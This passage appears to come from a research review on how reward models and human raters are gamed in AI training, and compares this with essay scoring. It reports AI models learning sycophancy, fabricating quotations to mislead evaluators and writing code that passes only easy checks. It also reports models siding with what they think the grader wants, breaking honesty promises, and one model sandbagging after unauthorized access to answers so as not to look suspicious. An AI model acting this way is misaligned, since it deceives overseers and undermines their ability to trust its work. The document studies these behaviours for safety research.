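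$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}$$

If 30% of answers agree initially, and agreeing answers have a reward of 1 while correcting answers have a reward of 0, the share that agree rises to 54% at $\beta = 1$ and 76% at $\beta = 2$.

A rater's severity has no effect in either theorem. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranks in Theorem 3, and in Theorem 1 it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The formulas also give no change if the original model never agrees with mistakes, because there is no such agreement to amplify.

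Under light pressure, training favors whichever kind of answer, agreeing or correcting, has the higher average reward. Under heavy pressure, the few highest-scoring answers can outweigh the average. Suppose that every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of correcting answers have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 3. Training makes agreement more common at $\beta = 2$ but less common at $\beta = 3$, because of the rare excellent corrections. Rare, highly rewarded flattering answers can likewise make agreement more common, even if correcting answers have the higher average reward. Raters who do well on a sample of typical outputs may therefore still do badly on the rare outputs that most affect training under heavy pressure.

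#### How the reward acquires the bias

Shapira and colleagues trace the preference for agreement back to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can tell the reward model which type to favour. For each such pair, take the probability $P$ that a labeler picks the agreeing answer and convert it to log-odds. Their measure of labeler bias is the average:

$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

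Under Theorem 4, when a reward model can reproduce the labelers' choices exactly, agreeing answers have the higher average reward if and only if $B$ is above zero. With the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in average reward equals $B$. If labelers pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every pair, $B$ is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, and training under light pressure will increase sycophancy. Theorem 5 extends the result to an imperfect reward model, as long as the bias is large compared with the model's errors.

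Counting wins can mislead here. Suppose that in 90% of pairs, labelers pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time, but in the other 10%, where that answer is outrageous, they pick it only 1% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet $B$ is about –0.09, so the reward favours corrections. An audit of labelers for sycophancy would need to measure how strongly they prefer one answer in different kinds of pair, as well as which answer wins more often.

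Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief. They didn't test this, but a developer could easily do so by having someone else label the answers.

#### What the experiments add

The researchers first tested public reward models trained on human comparisons. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored all 128 with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers generated to support the user had the higher average reward.

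They next split the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, and ran best-of-N on answers from a different model. As N grew, the winning answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. After reinforcement learning, that model was also more sycophantic than before.

The second result is partly a check on the mathematics, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winners. It also shows that a preference measured on one model's answers carried over to another's. The 30–40% figure is less secure because the two sets of instructions may have produced different tones as well as different conclusions, and reward models may score an encouraging tone higher whatever the conclusion. The researchers did not measure any labelers' bias, so only the proofs support the link from labels to reward.

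Their proposed remedy is to correct the reward and leave the labels alone, somewhat as a testing agency adjusts scores for a reader's known severity. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with false beliefs, just large enough to stop training from making them more common. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, the penalty is 1. This requires a reliable detector of such answers, and training could come to exploit the detector's mistakes too.

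### Why quality can eventually fall

In the best-of-16 example, increasing N always raises the expected maximum score, and the winner's quality rises in proportion. In real systems, however, quality often improves for a while as selection pressure increases, then declines even though the score keeps rising. Researchers call this *reward over-optimization*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human labels were too expensive for the number of tests they wanted, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labeled by the gold model. They then used the smaller models' scores either to select among a language model's answers or to train the language model, and checked with the gold model whether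 the answers had improved.

Gold scores rose and then fell. For best-of-N, they followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln N - \tfrac{N-1}{N}}$$

where $d$ measures the distance from the original model, and $a$ and $c$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = a/2c$ and has vanished at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues devised the formula from runs with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels both led to better gold scores.

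They also showed that independent errors following a bell curve cannot produce the decline, for the reason the best-of-16 example illustrates. They mainly attribute the decline to patterns that hold for ordinary outputs but fail for extreme ones. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and optimization then produces answers far longer than any in that data.

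*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a miniature version with three possible outputs. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a flawed reward gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst output has the highest reward, but that hardly matters while it is rare. Suppose it turns up once in a hundred tries and the other two are equally common. The average quality of the winner is then:

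| N | 1 | 5 | 16 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Selecting from a few outputs mostly replaces the second-best with the best, but selecting from hundreds nearly always yields the bad output that the rater overrates. A rater trainer who checked these scores on randomly chosen outputs would see this error about once in a hundred.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, created a similar flaw on purpose. They made a reward that matched true quality on most of 60,000 responses and contradicted it only at the top of the scale. True quality still rose and then fell as N grew. When the flaw affected just the top 5% of responses, choosing at random, with better odds for higher scores, raised quality by 10% over ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. They also proved that, under fairly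 general conditions, quality under best-of-N can change direction at most once as N grows.

Whether quality falls depends partly on how common very large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compared two cases in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, both with errors independent of quality. If very large errors are extremely rare, as with a bell curve, quality can keep rising as selection pressure increases. If they are more common, the highest scores come mostly from huge errors, and quality can fall back to where it started. Kwa and colleagues tested reward models that appeared to fit the first case, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

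The decline isn't confined to small or old models. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model on an imperfect reward and tested it on 320 questions before and after. After training, it got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously missed. Its answers also grew longer, with more citations and legal jargon. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a related effect in robot control. As N grew, the selected actions were increasingly ones whose predicted scores were too high, and less greedy selection helped only modestly.

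Aouad and colleagues extended Gao's method and found that more labels increase the best achievable gain slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises by about 40% from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested.

For rater training, the main limitation of both studies is that a model supplied the correct answers. They measure the gap between a reward model and its labels. Gao and colleagues state that they leave out the gap between the labels and what people really want, which appears when labelers choose an answer that only looks good. That second gap is the one rater training could narrow. A bias that labelers share adds to the reward model's own mistakes, so quality probably falls sooner than the curves show when the labelers are people.

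### When the reward changes too

Theorems 1 and 3 describe optimization against a fixed reward and assume unlimited labels and perfect optimization. Developers have neither, and they often retrain the reward model on new labels of the latest model's outputs. Wahi therefore distinguishes a model adapting to a fixed evaluator from a model and evaluator that change in response to each other.

Retraining helps with errors the reward model makes on unfamiliar outputs, because labelers now see those outputs and can mark them down. Gao and colleagues calculate that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also describes diminishing gains from each round.

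Fresh labels correct much less of a bias that the labelers share. If labelers still prefer answers that agree with the user, the new reward model learns the same preference, and training pushes further in the same direction. Labelers may instead tire of a trick once they see it in every answer, which would lower $w$. Or the new outputs may exploit a weakness that earlier ones didn't. The formulas can't predict which will happen because they treat $w$ as a constant, and only experiments with human evaluators can show how it changes.

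## Evidence that people and models shape work to please raters

Students and employees try to please their raters too. If they do it as successfully as AI models, research on rating human work already covers work designed to win approval, and one of the four differences between rating human work and judging AI outputs largely disappears.

### Essays written for the scorer

Students preparing for a writing test can memorize phrases that fit any topic, such as "This argument rests on several assumptions that deserve careful scrutiny." Such a sentence doesn't show how well the student understood the argument in the prompt. ETS researchers call this kind of text *shell language*. *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy* (Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues, 2013) used software to look for it in more than 200,000 GRE essays. One concern was that memorized shells make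 essays longer, and longer essays tend to score higher.

In 2005 Les Perelman, who taught writing at MIT, examined 54 sample essays that the College Board had published for the SAT, another US admissions test. He told the *New York Times* that scoring them by length alone would have given the right score more than 90% of the time. Some of the essays were samples for training raters, so a trainee could have matched the target scores by learning to reward length. The figure may overstate the link between length and score in ordinary essays, since sample essays are usually clear examples of each score. Length is also partly a sign of skill, because students with more to say write more.

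*Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how ETS asked writing experts to trick its essay-scoring software, e-rater. The experts answered GRE prompts with essays meant to make e-rater score them higher or lower than they deserved, and human readers scored the same essays for comparison. The experts found it easier to get scores that were too high. One of them wrote a few paragraphs and repeated them 37 times.

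Perelman later automated this kind of attack. In 2014 he and a group of students built the BABEL generator, which turns up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay full of rare words. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) reports that e-rater gave these essays high scores. By then, ETS researchers had responded to the weakness by developing a detector for BABEL essays, much as a developer might retrain a reward model.

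A person reading either kind of essay would have noticed the trick at once. These attacks show that people can exploit a program that imitates raters, not that they can fool human raters. Shell language is a better example of fooling people, because it reads like competent prose.

### Higher scores without more learning

Daniel Koretz, an education researcher, studies *score inflation*, meaning rises in test scores that exceed any rise in what students know. In 1991 he and his colleagues reported on a large school district that had replaced its maths test. The average third-grade score fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, but four years later it was back to its earlier level. The researchers then gave a sample of students the old test, which teachers no longer prepared them for. The average was about half a school year lower, meaning that much of the apparent progress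 applied only to the test then in use.

Koretz and Barron (1998) found a similar pattern in Kentucky, where schools faced rewards and penalties based on the state's test. Fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on that test in two years, but did not rise on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that carried no consequences for Kentucky's schools.

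Kentucky's test relied heavily on written answers, so some of the gain may have come from learning what scorers liked. But teachers could also have learned which topics and types of question to expect, and the study can't separate these explanations. It does show that inflation can be detected by measuring the same skill in a way that nobody has been preparing for.

### Flattering the supervisor

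Employees can influence their ratings more directly. Wayne and Liden (1995), in *Effects of Impression Management on Performance Ratings*, followed new employees and their supervisors, asking about the employees' tactics after six weeks and collecting performance ratings after six months. Employees who had tried to please the supervisor, for instance with compliments or favours, tended to seem more similar to the supervisor, and those who seemed similar tended to get better ratings. Employees who promoted themselves gained no such advantage.

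Higgins, Judge and Ferris (2003) combined studies of this kind in *Influence Tactics and Work Outcomes* and also found that ingratiation is associated with better performance ratings. These studies are correlational, so part of the higher rating may be deserved, since a considerate employee may both give compliments and be a good colleague.

People do shape their work and conduct for raters, so the first difference can't be that only AI outputs are optimized. None of these studies measured a trained rater's accuracy on the same kind of work before and after someone had optimized it, but an experiment with AI models did roughly that.

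### Models trained on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on approval makes a model right more often or only more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they compared two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the process behind InstructGPT.

One model answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset, choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had worked without a time limit. The other model solved programming problems from the APPS dataset, and a program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

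Wen and colleagues used three rewards, two for QuALITY and one for programming:

1. The *task-specific* reward model learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments like those in the experiment. These people also had no time limit.
2. The *general* reward model learned from 38,716 choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.
3. The programming model earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

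The third reward stands in for human judgment. In a pilot, evaluators mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program. Passing the two easiest tests correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Actual correctness correlated with their verdicts at only 0.49.

For their main experiment, Wen and colleagues hired evaluators with relevant experience. The 45 hired for QuALITY were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and the 20 hired for programming were students of computer science or electronic engineering. Each judged 10 practice outputs. The researchers then dropped those who were inaccurate, careless or cheating, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. That left 35 for QuALITY and 10 for programming. This process was mainly screening and included much less instruction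 than frame-of-reference training.

Evaluators had 3 minutes to judge an answer to a reading question and 10 minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments. The researchers sampled 250 questions from each dataset and showed evaluators outputs from before and after training, without saying which was which. No evaluator saw the same question twice.

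| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong judgments, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain that row's result. Evaluators approved wrong answers 24.1 percentage points more often with the task-specific reward, and wrong programs 18.3 points more often.

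In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and wrong judgments by 14.4. If correctness stayed the same, nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward on QuALITY, approval rose by only 6.0 points and wrong judgments by 15.6. On the same assumption, for every 100 answers they judged, evaluators approved about 11 more wrong ones and rejected about 5 more correct ones. Training had made both wrong and correct answers harder to judge, and evaluators were now wrong more than half the time.

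The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. Reduced effort didn't cause it either, because evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540.

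### How the trained models convinced people

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' explanations to find out why they had approved wrong outputs. On QuALITY, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the untrained model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. The trained model invented quotations containing statistics, and one evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The untrained model also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it argued for the same wrong answer throughout, and its reasoning errors were subtler.

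The trained programming model wrote programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed harder ones. One incorrect program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The model's code was also harder to follow, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on testing, the method that worked worst on these programs. They also tended to look for common mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of them.

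These tactics resemble a coached student's, since fluent structure and the absence of obvious mistakes earn credit the content doesn't deserve. They also matter for *halo*, because a rater who takes consistency as a sign of truth will make more mistakes as the arguments become more consistent. Raters could learn about each tactic in an hour, but knowing that quotations may be fake is of limited use to someone with no time to look them up.

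To test whether reinforcement learning itself caused the problem, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for true correctness and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than it had with the original rewards. On QuALITY, the model's arguments were often unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them, and evaluators tended to answer that they were unsure. In programming, evaluators' confidence better predicted whether they were right. The choice of reward therefore seems to matter more than the use of reinforcement learning.

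### How far to trust the result

The QuALITY experiment has a serious weakness because, according to Wen and colleagues' summary of their training data, the model received the question and answer options but not the passage. A model that can't see the passage has little chance of finding the right answer in it, and can only support its choice by making up quotations. The experiment therefore shows what approval training does to a model that lacks the information it needs. People do ask models questions the models can't answer, but the experiment is a poor guide to models that could have found the answer.

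In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attributed much of the result to bugs in the training code. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They did not dispute that training on human feedback gives models a reason to mislead people.

The programming model did see the whole problem, so that result is sounder in this respect. But its reward came from a fixed rule about two easy tests instead of a model trained on human choices, so it would naturally learn to write programs that pass easy tests. Neither experiment, then, shows the complete process, in which labelers judge outputs, a reward model learns from their judgments, and a model with a fair chance of being right learns to mislead the labelers instead.

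The time limits probably made the evaluators' task much harder. A QuALITY passage has about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, and most people would need around 15 minutes to read it. Evaluators with 3 minutes could only check parts of it. With more time, they might have caught many of the fake quotations. Both models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. A larger model would have fewer wrong answers to defend, but it could also defend those answers more convincingly.

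People who had passed a screening test became much less accurate when the outputs changed, even though they put in as much effort and the questions stayed the same. Most of the objections above don't affect this finding, which holds whether or not bugs made the outputs more misleading than normal training would have. A rater's accuracy on one model's outputs is therefore weak evidence of their accuracy on another's.

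Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, offers an explanation of why the change can be abrupt. If two kinds of answer earn almost the same reward, a tiny change in the reward can make a model switch from one to the other. A rater who can't distinguish a true argument from a persuasive false one creates such a near-tie. Xu interprets Wen and colleagues' results as a switch of this kind, from truthful to persuasive answers. He also argues that a small extra reward can break a tie in the right direction. If he's right, raters who are only slightly better at detecting false arguments could sometimes make a large difference to the model. However, Xu proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and we can't tell from the approval data whether a near-tie caused them.

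### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

Training could simply have made persuasive habits more common in Wen and colleagues' models, even if the models had no indication that they were being judged. Some recent models, however, appear to take account of being judged, like an employee who compliments the boss knowing that the boss writes the appraisal.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes *reward-hacking* from *reward-seeking*, which people often confuse. A model is reward-hacking if it gets a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. It is reward-seeking if it reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A program that learned to steer a boat in circles in a racing game, collecting points without finishing the race, was reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward. A model that considers cheating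 on a coding test, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without reward-hacking, and raters would see nothing wrong with its work.

Reward-seeking is hard to measure from outputs alone, because a model that optimizes for the grader's reward and one that follows the developer's intentions behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by changing what models believed about the grader.

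Their method works as follows:

1. They choose a pair of harmless alternatives, such as two ways of building a list in Python.
2. They train one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals in which the grader prefers the first way and users prefer the second.
3. They train another copy on documents in which these preferences are swapped.
4. They give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often each uses the first way.

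If both copies follow whichever style the grader supposedly prefers, the model is siding with the grader. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preference, and models assumed that everyone else shared it, so the researchers needed documents with opposite preferences. They put the information in training documents instead of the prompt partly because a model may recognise a test. One model, given the preferences in its prompt, reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

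The size of the effect is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ is how often the model chooses an option when it believes the grader prefers that option, and $R_2$ is how often it chooses the same option when it believes the grader prefers the alternative. A value of 0 means swapping the grader's preference made no difference, and a positive value means the model tended to choose whichever option it believed the grader preferred.

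To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at successive points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions tended to side more strongly with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, so the training had not simply made the model more willing to follow any preference it had read about.

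In another test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
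| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so documents in which the grader rewarded completion made little difference. But documents in which the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues take this as some evidence that a late version's good behaviour may depend on what it thinks the grader rewards.

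Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. Versions of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

Højmark and colleagues also collect examples from other developers. In one, from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, the model had gained access to the correct answers without permission. It deliberately submitted a worse solution, as students who copy an answer key sometimes do, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

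The o3 results come from versions without safety training and from coding tasks, where automated checks supplied much of the reward, so they don't show how a released chatbot treats a human labeler. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find reward-seeking. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or the wrong kind, for reward-seeking to develop. One negative result on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 finding, but it is evidence against assuming that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

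### Why such traits spread during training

Raters can make a habit more common without rewarding it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls this *trait hitchhiking* and models it with the Price equation, a formula for how traits change under natural selection. In a simple simulation, the reward depended only on an action's quality, and the researchers varied the correlation between quality and a separate trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. As in the covariance formulas for sycophancy, a trait that was absent at the start never appeared.

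If a model's better answers happen to sound more confident, raters who judge only the quality of the content will still train the model to sound more confident. Rater training can't prevent this, because the raters have made no mistake. It becomes a problem when the model also sounds more confident in answers that are wrong.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a toy model, presents the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

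The likely reason is that a trick for one kind of task earns a reward only on that task, while working out what the grader wants can help on all of them. If training covers 1,000 kinds of task, it may reinforce the general strategy 1,000 times as widely as any single trick. Students who take many subjects benefit from exam technique in the same way. Developers usually add more varied tasks to stop models from learning narrow tricks, but if this hypothesis is right, the added variety may also teach models to work out what the grader wants.

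### Number of attempts and a copy of the rater

Some differences between human and AI optimization are matters of degree. A student may take an admissions test two or three times and wait days or weeks for each score. Wen and colleagues' QuALITY model trained on 8,525 questions, with a score for every answer, and Gao and colleagues selected from as many as 60,000 answers to a prompt. Students also make many attempts as a group, since they can share what works through teachers and coaching companies. But those lessons take years to spread and each student has to learn them again, while a model keeps what it learns from each attempt.

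Reward models make the AI case different in kind from the human one. AI developers normally train a reward model to imitate labelers' judgments, and the language model can try outputs on it without using any of the labelers' time. An employee has no such copy of a supervisor to practise compliments on.

Students have come close to this with automated scoring, since Perelman could submit nonsense to e-rater as often as he liked. His essays exploited weaknesses that e-rater didn't share with people, so a human check would have exposed them. Practising on a copy is more dangerous when the rater has the same weaknesses. Wen and colleagues' general reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena users, not from the evaluators who later judged the answers, yet those evaluators still approved 23.5 points more of the wrong ones. The missing passage makes this number hard to interpret, but some of what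 worked on the reward model evidently also worked on people it hadn't learned from.

The reward model also changes what raters see. Essay readers see clumsy attempts to impress them as well as skilful ones, and by the hundredth essay that opens with the same memorized sentence, they may learn to ignore it. In AI training, the reward model receives the clumsy attempts and labelers see mostly the outputs it didn't score badly, so they have fewer chances to notice a tactic while it is still easy to spot.

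A developer who tests raters on one version of a model should test them again on the next, because raters can apply the same standards as before and still become less accurate when the outputs change. ETS also retests its readers, before every shift, but it does so because their standards may have drifted.

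## Trained essay markers tested on machine-written essays

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers have given machine-written essays to people who normally mark students' work. Most of the essays came from a plain request to a chatbot, and nobody selected them to suit these markers' preferences. The studies therefore show how well a marker's skill carries over to machine-written essays before a model has been optimized for that marker's approval.

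### GRE raters and ten language models

Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, tested professional raters from ETS's GRE program. Ten language models each wrote 100 essays on each of two GRE prompts, 2,000 in all, and were told to keep to about 500 words. One prompt was a recommendation that governments not fund research whose consequences are unclear, and the other was a claim that to understand a society one must study its major cities. The raters scored the essays from 0 to 6 with the usual rubric and did not know that any were machine-written. E-rater, ETS's scoring engine, also scored them.

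| Model | Average from human raters | Average from e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 |
| Llama 3 | 4.17 | 4.96 |
| Bard | 4.02 | 4.71 |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 |
| Mistral | 3.85 | 4.53 |
| Koala | 3.79 | 4.45 |
| Llama (original) | 1.82 | 4.04 |

On the GRE scale, a 4 means a competent analysis and a 5 means a thoughtful, well-developed one. The raters' averages for the best models fell between the two. E-rater gave every model a higher average than the raters did. If it had added the same amount to every essay, the difference would cancel out in comparisons, as a rater's severity does. The two columns rank the models in nearly the same order, with only GPT-4o and Gemini swapped.

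The problems are worse in the individual scores. The raters gave 78% of the original Llama's essays a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or higher. The raters divided GPT-4's essays almost evenly between 4s and 5s, but e-rater gave 98% of them a 5. Anyone using e-rater's whole-number scores to choose the best of 16 GPT-4 essays would find nearly all of them tied.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the human raters noticed shallow content behind the good grammar and scored more accurately than e-rater. That is easy to believe for the original Llama but is an assumption for the better models, because nobody checked the human scores against an independent standard. The raters may also have given undeserved credit for fluency, though less than e-rater did. The published results contain only one human score per essay, so we can't tell whether a second rater would have given 5s to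 the same GPT-4 essays.

Agreement between raters would be a poor check on their scoring here. They gave 82.5% of Llama 3's essays a 4 and 16.5% a 5. Two people assigning scores at random in those proportions would agree 71% of the time, more often than ACT's readers did when scoring ideas and analysis.

The study used models from 2023 and 2024 and only two prompts. Current models write much better, so their scores would probably bunch nearer the top of the scale, leaving raters even less room to distinguish between essays.

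### Why fluency stops predicting quality

ETS explains that its E-rater software cannot read. It measures features such as grammatical errors, word length and the number of parts in an essay, and weights them to predict human scores. *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) explains that this works for students because those who write accurate, well-organized prose often reason better too, so the software can use good prose as a sign of good reasoning. That sign is unreliable for language models, which write clean prose even when their arguments are weak.

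Zhong and colleagues compared the machine essays with 200 that people had written for the GRE in 2021, before ChatGPT. All ten models made fewer errors in mechanics and usage than the human writers. GPT-4o made more points per essay than the human writers but developed each one less. Converted from e-rater's logarithms, the figures imply that a typical GPT-4o essay had about 12 parts of 44 words each, compared with about 8 parts of 73 words in a human essay.

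Suppose a scoring engine predicts an essay's reasoning from its fluency, and the two have a correlation of 0.7 among students. If both are measured in standard deviations from the student average, the best prediction of reasoning is 0.7 times fluency. A machine essay with a fluency of 2 therefore gets a predicted reasoning score of 1.4. If its reasoning is only average, the engine overrates that reasoning by 1.4 standard deviations.

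The other problem arises because all the machine essays are fluent. Let $\rho$ be the correlation among students, and $u$ the spread of fluency in the machine essays as a fraction of its spread among students. If an extra unit of fluency still goes with as much extra reasoning as before, and predictions are as uncertain as before, the correlation among machine essays is

$$\rho' = \frac{\rho u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}$$

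With $\rho = 0.7$ and $u = 0.2$, the correlation falls to 0.19. Fluency then barely helps a marker tell a good machine essay from a bad one, even though its relationship to reasoning hasn't changed.

A feature can stop indicating quality just because the essays come from a new population of authors, even if no one is trying to game the scoring engine as Perelman did with his nonsense essays. The gap between e-rater and the human raters was largest for the original Llama, which had no training on human preferences.

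Scoring software trained on human essays can err in either direction on machine-written ones, depending on the type of software. *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues, 2023) trained several kinds on human essays and applied them to 3,023 essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The scorers that were most accurate on human essays used transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They rated GPT's essays 10–15% higher than people's, while programs that relied on counted features rated people's essays considerably higher. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) tested five LLMs as judges and found that they scored consistently but agreed poorly with human raters.

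People can learn the same shortcut as e-rater. A reader who has marked thousands of student essays may treat clean prose as a sign of clear thinking, and practice on ordinary student samples would seldom correct this habit.

### A Korean rubric at its ceiling

A single overall score doesn't show which qualities raised or lowered it. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored 30 Korean essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. Students wrote six of the essays, and four language models wrote six each after being told to write at an elementary-, middle- or high-school level.

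The machine essays averaged 71.79 points and the student essays 53.44, a gap of 18.35. Spelling and suitably formal language accounted for 8.19 points, or 44.7% of the gap. The three readers gave the 24 machine essays the maximum for spelling in all 72 of their ratings, and the maximum for formality in 70 of them.

| Criterion and maximum score | Student average | Range of the four models' averages |
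|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage (10) | 5.28 | 10.00 for all |
| Suitably formal language (5) | 1.39 | 4.72–5.00 |
| Sufficient evidence (5) | 1.89 | 3.06–4.61 |
| Depth of evidence (5) | 1.61 | 2.78–4.17 |
| Creative content (10) | 4.44 | 0.56–2.78 |
| Natural Korean phrasing (5) | 3.89 | 2.22–3.06 |

The right-hand column matters most for judging AI outputs, because a labeler normally compares one machine answer with another. Spelling scores differed by nearly five points between the models and the students but did not differ at all between models. The readers applied the rubric correctly, but it awards full marks when errors affect fewer than 1% of words, which is hard for a student and easy for a model. Evidence scores still differed between models by about a point and a half out of 5.

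Scores for creative content also varied between models, but the readers disagreed about them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a single reader's scores had a reliability of 0.19 for creative content, compared with 0.61 for the total score. Two readers gave the student essays their highest averages for creative content, 6.67 and 5.00. The third gave the student essays an average of 1.67 and preferred the essays from Qwen2, a Chinese model. The disagreement may reflect the rubric more than the essays' creativity, since the rubric describes only two scores, 10 for yes and 0 for no.

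A serious flaw in the study is that the readers helped write the rubric after guessing the sources of 30 other essays and learning the answers. The national framework they started from gave expression 10 of 45 points. Their rubric gave it 50 of 100, including a new criterion for creative style, and also added a criterion for creative content. The size and make-up of the gap therefore depend partly on choices the readers made after seeing how machine and student essays differed.

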